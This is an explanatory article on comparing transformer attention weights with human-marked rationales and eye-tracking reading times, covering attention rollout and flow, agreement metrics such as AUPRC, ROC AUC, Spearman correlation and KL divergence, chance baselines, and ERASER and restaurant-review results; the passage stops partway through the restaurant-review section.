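# Measuring the plausibility of attention against human rationales and eye-tracking data

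## What are attention, human rationales, gaze and plausibility?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. As it processes a text, it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each piece of the text contributes to the model's internal representation of every other piece. Researchers often display these weights as a heat map over the words, and viewers can easily assume that the darkest words decided the model's output. One way to judge such a display is to compare it with the words a person marks as the reason for a decision, or with how long readers' eyes rest on each word. This comparison measures the plausibility of attention, meaning how well it matches what people find convincing or would point to themselves. Researchers use a separate term, faithfulness, for whether the weights show what the output depended on.

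### Attention weights

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) analyzes BERT, a much-studied transformer from Google, on text where about 8% of words split into several tokens. BERT also adds a marker token at the start of the input and a separator token after each passage.

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the rule by which the model then mixes these vectors:

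softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

An attention head (one unit that applies this rule) computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked up, one row per token. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of query and key, so a text of n tokens produces an n-by-n table of scores. The head divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, because long vectors tend to give very large scores, which make the network hard to train. The softmax function then exponentiates every score and divides each result by the total for its row, so that the row adds up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the attention weights. The head then averages the value vectors using each token's row of weights, and the result is that token's new vector.

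Each layer of a transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, joins their outputs, and uses a small network to process each token separately. The output of one layer is the input to the next. The base-sized BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for each text. A text of 100 tokens has 1.44 million weights, and anyone who wants one score per word has to decide how to combine them.

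The choice matters because the heads differ so much. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found four heads that gave more than half of their attention, on average, to the previous token. On parsed newspaper text, another head linked direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators. Yet from layer 5 upwards, changing the weight on a separator hardly altered BERT's output, so a large weight does not necessarily mean a large influence. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the separator when the head's own function does not apply.

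Attention weights are also harder to interpret from the second layer on, because the vectors that a head mixes are already mixtures. The vector at the position of the word "film" already contains information from its neighbours, so a weight on that position is not quite a weight on the word. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) give this mixing as the likely reason attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. Weights taken directly from one layer, without accounting for earlier mixing, are called raw attention.

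Models also differ in which tokens can attend to which. In an encoder, every token can attend to every other, while in a decoder a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The decoder sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so nearly half of the table is zeros. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes BERT and RoBERTa as encoder-only models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 as decoder-only models, and T5 and BART as encoder-decoder models. Masking complicates comparisons with people because, whatever the words mean, the first word in a decoder can receive weight from every token and the last word only from itself.

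### Human rationales

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people labelling texts to also highlight the evidence for each label. The researchers wanted to train classifiers on fewer examples. Later researchers used such highlights as a standard for checking the words selected in a model's explanation.

How good a standard human rationales make depends on what the annotators had to do. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is enough to justify the label "negative", but the rest of the sentence also shows that the review is negative. Typical instructions encourage annotators to mark a short selection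 of evidence that is enough to justify the label, rather than all the evidence. An attention map that also highlights the second phrase would then lose points, even though that phrase supports the label too.

The wording of the instructions varies too. Some researchers ask for words that "justify" the label and others for words that are "essential" or merely "relevant", and Wiegreffe and Marasović note that these differences affect what people mark. Some datasets also add formal rules, so the highlights reflect those rules as well as the annotators' reasons. In e-SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, but could mark words only in the second sentence for a neutral pair.

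Annotators agree fairly well on rationales. DeYoung and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged across six datasets from 0.62, for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.85, for checking factual claims. Because the annotators don't agree completely, no attention map could match them all.

People usually mark a rationale after reaching a decision, and the reasons they give are not always what caused it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. A rationale is therefore good evidence of what a person would offer as a reason, but weaker evidence of what went on while they were reading.

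### Eye movements in reading

An eye tracker records people's behaviour while they read. Their eyes rest on one spot for about a fifth of a second, a pause called a fixation, and then jump to the next. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard measures that researchers derive from these pauses and jumps. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 360 people reading newspaper articles in English, provides typical values for ordinary reading.

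| Measure | Meaning | Mean in OneStop |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on a word | 194 ms |
| Gaze duration | All fixations on a word before the eyes first leave it | 215 ms |
| Total reading time | All fixations on a word, including later returns | 307 ms |
| Skip rate | Share of words with no fixation at all | 36% |
| Regression rate | Share of jumps that go backwards in the text | 23% |

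The three durations leave out words that a reader skipped. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) compares model explanations with total reading time, which some researchers call total fixation duration or dwell time. According to *Cuentos*, a corpus of eye movements on Spanish stories, early measures mainly reflect automatic processes such as recognising a word, while late measures reflect more deliberate ones. Total reading time combines the two, because it includes both the first encounter with a word and every regression back to it.

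Gaze also changes with the reader's purpose. In OneStop, half of the readers saw the comprehension question before the paragraph and half only afterwards. Berzak and colleagues report that those who saw the question first spent less time on the articles (23.1 minutes against 28.9) and answered more questions correctly (86.9% against 81.2%). Comparisons between gaze and attention therefore need to distinguish natural reading, for general understanding, from task reading, in which a person looks for an answer or a label.

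Hooge and colleagues warn against treating a long reading time as a sign that a word mattered without further evidence. A reader may linger because a passage is difficult, because it is pleasant or for no particular reason. They cite an experiment in which four people read a whole novel and reported when their minds had wandered. Just before those reports, the readers' fixations were longer than usual, but their length no longer depended on how common the words were, which suggests that the readers were barely processing the words.

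Rationales and gaze overlap only partly. Brandl and colleagues tested this with webcam recordings of people who searched short texts for the answer to a question. The rationale was the answer itself, typically two or three words long, which other people had already marked. The researchers measured overlap as the probability that a random word from the answer had a longer reading time than a random word from elsewhere in the text, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The averages were around 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German. Webcams are less precise than laboratory trackers, which may have lowered the scores, though discarding the poorer recordings and wrong answers raised them only marginally. An attention map could therefore match one human reference well and the other badly.

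### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Palikhe and colleagues still organise their survey of the field around the same two terms.

Jacovi and Goldberg show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ by imagining a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result, even though none of the highlights would be related to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation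 was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Researchers usually measure an attention map's overlap with human rationales rather than asking people whether they find the map convincing. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists the usual scores, including precision, recall and the area under the precision-recall curve. Overlap is a reasonable proxy because people are presumably convinced by the words they would have marked themselves. Reading times are a weaker proxy because readers do not choose most of their fixations as evidence for anything. A match with gaze shows that the map resembles human reading, but it is only indirect evidence that people would accept the map as an explanation.

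Tests of faithfulness leave people out and intervene on the model's input. The commonest kind is erasure: delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two scores. Let x be the text, r the words that the explanation selects, and p the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

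sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives the "horrendous film" review a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.60 without the selected words and to 0.90 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.35, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the probability should fall sharply without the selected words and barely change with only those words. A negative comprehensiveness means that the probability rose when the selected words were removed.

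Attention gives every token a weight, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff to select tokens. DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-ranked tokens as a human rationale contains on average in that dataset, or repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also run the test on tokens in random order, because deleting almost any tokens weakens the model's prediction somewhat. On film reviews, random orderings scored 0.06 for comprehensiveness.

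Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure methods assume the parts of a text contribute independently, which may not be true of the film review. Without "extraordinarily horrendous", the refusal to waste more words can still be enough for the model to make the same prediction, so the score would be low even if the model had relied on the deleted phrase. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to fail some test, since any explanation simplifies the model, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than give a yes or no.

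### The dispute of 2019

Vaswani and colleagues hoped attention would make models easier to interpret, and for a time many researchers treated attention weights as explanations. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, and separately Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, published experiments that cast doubt on whether these explanations were faithful. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter then criticised Jain and Wallace's test. Researchers had already compared model explanations with human signals, but the dispute gave the comparison a clearer purpose, because if attention might be plausible without being faithful, each property had to be measured separately. Jain and Wallace later helped build ERASER, which scores the same token weights both against human rationales and by erasure. Brandl and colleagues describe a series of studies from 2021 onwards that also compared attention with readers' eye movements,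 in natural and task reading and in several languages.

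## How is agreement between attention and people calculated?

For one sentence, the base-sized BERT produces 144 tables of attention weights, an annotator marks a few words, and an eye tracker records a reading time for each word. To compare them, a researcher has to reduce the tables to one score per word and then choose a measure of agreement. Researchers do both in different ways, so two published figures for "attention" may come from quite different calculations.

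### From tables of weights to one score per word

Researchers usually average attention over the heads of the last layer, because that layer is closest to the prediction. In *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022) compared reading times in four languages with this average and with the same average from the first layer. They included the first layer because earlier research suggested that early layers hold information closer to single words.

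Other researchers select particular heads. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) averages heads 10 to 16 of the final layer, because earlier work had found such heads closest to human attention. This choice suits the goal of training a model to predict where programmers look, but it would be circular in a test of whether attention resembles human reading. With 144 heads to choose from, some will match human attention by chance, so a researcher who picks the best one needs to check it on new sentences.

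Each table still has a weight for every pair of tokens, with the weights a token gives in its row and the weights it receives in its column. Averaging along a row is useless because every row adds up to 1, so its mean is always 1 divided by the number of tokens. Researchers who want a mean therefore average down the columns. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the largest weight in each token's vector, which preserves a single strong weight that a mean would dilute.

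If the model is a classifier, a researcher can also use only the row of the marker token at the start of the text. BERT's label comes from the final vector at that position, so the marker's row in the last layer shows which positions feed directly into that vector. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict the words that people mark from BERT's last-layer weights. For the sentiment of film reviews, the weights from the marker to each word worked much better than the weights from each word to the marker (0.40 against 0.27 on the F1 score defined below). For hate speech, the weights from words to the marker were slightly better (0.50 against 0.48).

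Some human data make this reduction unnecessary. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compares attention weights with the backward jumps of readers' eyes, so it keeps a separate weight for each link from a word back to an earlier one.

People mark and look at whole words, but tokenizers can split a word into pieces, so the researcher has to merge the pieces' scores. Suppose a tokenizer splits "lifeless" into "life", with a weight of 0.12, and "less", with 0.08. Morger and colleagues would add the two and get 0.20. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, 2022) and Mihaila would take the larger, 0.12. Adding keeps the sentence's total at 1, but it tends to favour long and rare words, which tokenizers split most often and readers also look at for longer.

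Readers never see marker and separator tokens, so Morger and colleagues discard those tokens' scores. This can discard most of the attention weight, because much of it goes to separators in BERT's middle layers. Brandl and colleagues also ignore the first and last token of each sentence, because the sentence border can distort a transformer's weights there.

The last step is to divide each score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. Morger and colleagues average total reading times over readers, then normalise them within each sentence. Sood and colleagues normalise over whole documents of 200 to 250 words, because their participants needed the entire document to answer a question.

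Dividing each word's value by the sentence total never changes the order of words within a sentence, but it does affect the correlation when a researcher pools words from many sentences. The average word has a share of 0.20 in a five-word sentence but only 0.025 in a 40-word sentence, so pooled attention and gaze shares will correlate to some extent even if they disagree within every sentence. Morger and colleagues avoid this by calculating a correlation for each sentence and averaging the results.

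Brandl and colleagues calculated the correlation both ways, using reading times from people who were looking for relations between entities in Wikipedia sentences. With all words pooled, the correlation was 0.56 for BERT's attention flow (a method explained below) and 0.49 for the attention weights of a much smaller network. Averaged over sentences, it was 0.61 for both, so BERT's lead depended on the pooling.

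### Attention rollout and attention flow

Averaging the last layer's weights cannot undo the mixing of information from different words in earlier layers. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing the weights back to the input words. Both need only each layer's attention weights, which Abnar and Zuidema average over the heads.

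Both methods start with the same correction. A transformer adds the input of each attention step to its output (a residual connection), so a token carries its old vector forward whatever its attention weights are. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by giving half of the weight to the token itself:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the layer's table of weights, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

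An invented case with two layers shows how the methods differ. Suppose a model reads only the words "dull film", and a researcher wants to know how much each word contributes to the final vector at the position of "film". The relevant weights, before and after the correction, are:

| Position | Raw weight on "dull" | Raw weight on "film" | Corrected, "dull" | Corrected, "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
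| "dull", layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "film", layer 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| "film", layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In attention rollout, a weight is the proportion of information that passes along a link. The researcher multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products. Information from the input word "dull" can reach the final "film" vector through the "dull" position in layer 1 (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18) or through the "film" position (0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36), so the total for "dull" is 0.54. The total for the input word "film" is 0.02 + 0.44 = 0.46. For a whole text, the researcher does the same calculation by multiplying the corrected tables of all the layers together.

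In attention flow, a weight is a capacity, like the width of a pipe, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest link. The two paths carry 0.20 and 0.45 for "dull" and 0.10 and 0.55 for "film", so each word totals 0.65. In a deeper network, several paths can share a link, and adding up what each path could carry alone may exceed that link's capacity. Researchers then need a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard method for finding the most that a network can carry between two points.

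On this example, raw attention in layer 2 ranks "film" first (0.60 against 0.40), rollout ranks "dull" first, and flow gives a tie. Abnar and Zuidema saw a similar difference on real sentences, where rollout's scores were more focused and flow's were spread over a group of important tokens.

Flow also requires a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square, so doubling the length multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout. Morger and colleagues left flow out for one combination of model and corpus because it required too much computation, and *AtMan* (2023), which presents a different explanation method, describes flow as too slow to evaluate on large language models.

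To test rollout and flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the model's probability for the right answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention's ranking of the tokens correlated only weakly with the ranking from this test (0.29), while rollout and flow reached 0.71 and 0.70. Abnar and Zuidema also compared all three methods with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token, on a small BERT-type model trained to judge film reviews, but those correlations stayed below 0.15.

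Rollout and flow are approximations because they follow the attention weights and residual connections but ignore the contents of the value vectors and the effect of the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes rollout as a summary of how attention passes information along, not an exact account of how the model's vectors change. Rollout also ignores the output, as *AtMan* points out, so by default it gives the same map for "positive" as for "negative". In decoders, both methods favour the first tokens unless the researcher corrects for causal masking.

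### Agreement with marked words

In the next example, also invented, a single annotator marked "dull" and "lifeless" as the reasons for calling a review negative. The gaze row gives each word's share of the total reading time.

| | The | acting | was | dull | and | lifeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Marked | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
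| Gaze | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Letters | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Token F1 compares two sets of words, so the researcher has to turn the attention scores into a selection. Precision is the share of selected words that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the selection includes. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

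If the researcher selects as many words as the annotator marked, the selection is "dull" and "acting", and precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) instead selects every word that scores at or above the median. That would add "lifeless", raising precision to 0.67, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.80, although the attention weights are the same. To reduce this dependence on one cutoff, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports both an F1 averaged over 19 cutoffs and an F1 for a selection with as many words as the annotator marked.

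A badly chosen cutoff can make the score almost meaningless. In a test on ungrammatical sentences, Mihaila selected the top 15 tokens because the training rationales averaged that length. In sentences with fewer than 15 tokens, this selected every token. Raw attention had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.21 and an F1 of 0.35. Highlighting every word would also give a recall of 1.00, and several other explanation methods had nearly the same scores, so little can be learned from this F1 about where the attention went.

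Token F1 treats every word separately, but annotators often mark phrases. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also use intersection over union (IOU), the number of words two phrases share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. They count a selected phrase as a match if its IOU with a human phrase is above 0.5, and they calculate F1 from these matches. If the annotator had marked "dull and lifeless" as one phrase, a selection of "dull and" would have an IOU of 2/3 and count as a full match.

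Other researchers use the name "IOU-F1" for different scores. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) defines it as 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), calculated on all selected and all marked words together. For a single text, this equals token F1. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* defines it as the IOU itself. With "dull" and "acting" selected, the first formula gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.33.

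AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids a cutoff by testing all of them. Palikhe and colleagues write it as a sum over the ranked words, a form also known as average precision:

AUPRC = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall of the top n words. Only marked words add to the sum, because recall doesn't change at unmarked words. In the example, "dull" ranks first, where precision is 1, and "lifeless" ranks third, where precision is 2/3. Each accounts for half of the recall, so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83.

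The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher attention score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The example has two marked and four unmarked words, which makes eight pairs. The marked word scores higher in seven of them, all except "lifeless" against "acting", so the ROC AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

ROC AUC and AUPRC can differ widely in long texts. If a 1,000-word review has ten marked words and attention ranks them in places 11 to 20, each marked word ranks above 980 of the 990 unmarked words, and ROC AUC is 0.99. But the ten highest-ranked words are all unmarked, which lowers AUPRC to 0.33. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* uses AUPRC as its main measure because annotators typically mark a small share of a text.

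All these scores need a rule for annotators who disagree. A researcher can use only the words that most annotators marked, or keep the disagreement. *Disagreeing Rationales* keeps the disagreement and calculates AUPRC against graded marks, so attention scores best when it gives the most weight to the words most annotators agree on.

### Agreement with reading times

Reading times are already graded, so no one has to choose a cutoff. The commonest measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the words in two rankings. Without ties, it is:

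ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. In the example, "lifeless" comes first by gaze and third by attention, and "dull" third by gaze and first by attention. "The" and "was" each differ by one place. The squared differences add up to 10, and ρ is 1 − 60/210 = 0.71.

Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it does not reflect how much longer readers spent on "lifeless" than on any other word. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and gives 0.55 for the same data.

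Sood and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of shares that each add up to 1. With H for a word's share of human gaze and M for its share of the model's attention, it is:

KL = Σ H × log(H/M)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical, and larger values mean less agreement, with no upper limit. The example gives 0.15 with natural logarithms. Most of the disagreement comes from "lifeless", which has 0.42 of the gaze but only 0.20 of the attention. Swapping H and M changes the result to 0.13, so a paper has to state the direction. If a word has some gaze but zero attention, the divergence is infinite.

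KL divergence also depends on how concentrated the attention is. Squaring the six attention weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 would keep the words in the same order, so the Spearman correlation would still be 0.71. But the KL divergence would more than double, to 0.33, which is worse than the 0.26 from giving all six words equal weight.

### Chance levels and the human ceiling

To interpret a score, researchers need to know what weights assigned without any information about the text would achieve. The chance level is 0.5 for ROC AUC and 0 for Spearman correlation. For AUPRC, it is roughly the share of words that the annotator marked, or 0.33 in the example, because that is the precision of a random selection. Chance AUPRC is higher in very short texts. Averaged over every possible ranking of the six words in the example, it is 0.53, and two of the 15 possible placements of the marked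 words score 0.83 or more. For KL divergence, equal weights are a natural baseline.

It is also worth trying a simple property of the words. The table compares attention with the number of letters in each word.

| Measure | Attention | Word length | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| ROC AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Token F1, top two words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Spearman correlation with gaze | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0 |
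| KL divergence from gaze (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

This attention map looks very good by ROC AUC but mediocre by F1. It does reasonably well against chance on every measure. But word length matches the marked words equally well and the gaze much better, so the example offers no evidence that attention captures anything about the words beyond their length. One sentence also can't settle the question, because two unrelated rankings of six words reach a Spearman correlation of 0.71 or more about 7% of the time. Researchers therefore average over hundreds of sentences.

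Chance levels vary so much between datasets that raw scores are not comparable across them. DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random scores and measured an AUPRC of 0.01 on long reports of medical trials, 0.26 on film reviews and 0.59 on short commonsense questions. Attention scored 0.42 on the film reviews, which is 0.16 above chance. Its score on the questions was higher, at 0.61, but only 0.02 above chance.

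Scores can also fall below chance. For sentiment classification of film-review sentences, Mihaila compared explanations with a baseline that marked tokens at random, at the same rate as in the training data. The baseline had a token F1 of 0.26, raw attention from the last layer had 0.33, and attention rollout had only 0.13. Rollout accounts for the mixing between layers, but this does not guarantee a better match with people.

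The human ceiling, at the other end of the scale, is the level at which people agree with one another. If a second annotator marked all three words of "dull and lifeless" in the example, the two annotators' token F1 would be 0.80, so attention's 0.50 should be judged against 0.80 rather than 1. In DeYoung and colleagues' datasets, the token F1 between people ranges from 0.62 to 0.87.

For gaze, Brandl and colleagues used 48 sentences that people read once for general understanding and once while looking for a relation. The two sets of reading times had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This is a more realistic target for attention than 1, but it probably underestimates how well people agree when they read for the same purpose.

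A ceiling based on agreement between annotators is reliable only if they mark enough of the same examples. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators each marked eight examples per dataset, only three of which were the same for everyone. Their agreement ranged from high to low depending on the dataset, but three examples are too few to locate the ceiling precisely.

The ceiling also depends on whose marks serve as the reference. In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) had three people highlight the words that showed the sentiment of each restaurant review. On 50-word reviews, one person's highlights predicted another's with a ROC AUC of 0.73 to 0.75. The attention weights of a recurrent network (an older design) that read the text both forwards and backwards scored 0.69 to 0.70 against individual annotators, about four-fifths of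 the way from chance to the ceiling.

The same attention weights scored 0.79 against only the words that all three people had highlighted, which is above the level at which the annotators agreed with one another, and 0.64 against every word that at least one person had highlighted. The words that everyone highlights are presumably the most obvious ones, about five per review, and they are an easier target than any one person's choices, so the 0.79 does not mean that the network was better than people at finding the important words. Highlights are also all-or-nothing, so they can't rank one highlighted word above another, whereas attention weights can rank every word and score higher as a result.

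## Does attention pick out the words people mark as their reasons?

Attention usually ranks the words people mark somewhat above the rest, but the match is close in some cases and no better than chance in others. The best-known evidence comes from two older studies, the ERASER benchmark and a study of restaurant reviews. Both use attention weights from a single layer on top of a recurrent network. Transformers have many attention heads, and their results differ widely depending on which weights researchers use.

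### Results on seven datasets

ERASER combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for a label or an answer.

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average tokens per text | Token F1 between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, for a question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 0.62 |
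| Movie Reviews | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true | 303 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a commonsense question | 28 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.80 |

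Some of the human agreement figures are a little high because, for BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks. Only two people annotated each film review, so the majority presumably consisted of the words both had marked. On average, 69% of the words one annotator marked were in this shared set. If both marked about the same number of words, their token F1 with each other was about 0.69, rather than the reported 0.80.

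To get attention weights, the researchers passed each text through BERT and then through a recurrent network that processes it in both directions. An attention layer gave each position one weight, and the classifier used the weighted average of the network's vectors. BERT could not handle the very long texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ, so for these the researchers replaced it with GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context.

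Gradient saliency and LIME are two other ways to score the same model's tokens. Gradient saliency measures how much a small change to a token would change the output. LIME makes many altered copies of the text, records the model's predictions for them and fits a simple model to the results. The table compares the AUPRC of attention, these two methods and random scores.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
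|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention has the highest score on five of the seven datasets, though on CoS-E it barely beats random scores. On FEVER it scores just below random, and on e-SNLI both LIME and the gradient match the words people marked better than attention does.

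The way people marked the texts probably explains part of this. Annotators marked phrases in the film reviews, but whole sentences in most of the other datasets. A marked sentence includes words such as "the" and "of", so attention scores lower if it picks out only the most informative words. On FEVER, a marked piece of evidence averages about 30 tokens, compared with 7 or 8 in the film reviews. But this can't be the full explanation, because LIME reached 0.291 on FEVER against the same marks.

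### The high scores on long documents

Attention's scores on Evidence Inference and BoolQ look far better than the others, but the Evidence Inference model did poorly at its task, with an F1 of only 0.429 when choosing among three answers. Such a model is unlikely to have found the right passages in articles of nearly 5,000 tokens.

Training the attention on human marks could produce a high score. DeYoung and colleagues trained several other models in the benchmark on the marks, but they describe no such training for this one. On BoolQ, a pair of BERT models trained on the marks reached a token F1 of only 0.134. Token F1 and AUPRC are different measures, but attention without such training is unlikely to have done so much better.

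Tied scores may be the real cause. Suppose attention gives every token the same weight. Any cutoff then selects either nothing or the whole text. Selecting the whole text gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of marked tokens, which is about 0.014 on Evidence Inference. By convention, the precision-recall curve starts at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0. If the software joins these two points with a straight line, the area underneath is:

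(1 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.507

The published score is 0.506. The same calculation for BoolQ gives 0.537, fairly close to the published 0.525. On Evidence Inference, deleting the tokens with the highest attention also changed the model's output about as much as deleting random ones, as one would expect if the ranking were arbitrary. This explanation is a conjecture that only rerunning the models could confirm. Average precision, the sum that Palikhe and colleagues use for AUPRC, would avoid the problem because it would give fully tied scores a value of 0.014.

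Without these two datasets, attention performs best on three of the remaining five and is far above chance only on the film reviews. This is much weaker evidence that attention is generally plausible.

### Whether the marked words affected the output

DeYoung and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of each ranking. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), which is the average fall in the model's probability when they deleted the top-ranked tokens.

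| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Both the gradient and LIME beat attention on every dataset. The contrast with plausibility is clearest on MultiRC, where attention matched the human marks better than LIME did (0.244 against 0.208), but deleting LIME's top tokens lowered the model's probability about six times as much. Except on the film reviews, deleting the tokens with the most attention was never much more damaging than deleting random ones.

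LIME has an advantage in this test because it derives its scores from the model's predictions on altered texts, and the test also alters the text. The gradient lacks this direct advantage but still beat attention throughout.

The results for sufficiency are less one-sided. This test measures how far the probability falls when only the top tokens are kept, so a smaller fall is better. LIME again beat attention on all seven datasets, though by only 0.004 on the film reviews. Attention beat the gradient on five. Attention did worst on e-SNLI, where keeping the tokens with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random tokens.

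### Restaurant reviews

Sen and colleagues studied a single task, judging restaurant reviews, in more depth. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's page for the data, *YELP-HAT Dataset*, lists 15,000 sets of highlights, three for each of 5,000 Yelp reviews.

The researchers first ran a pilot with eight people to decide when participants should highlight words. Agreement was 73% when people read the whole review and judged it first, and 69% when they could highlight as they read. The main study therefore used the first procedure, although it meant that people were justifying a judgement they had already made.

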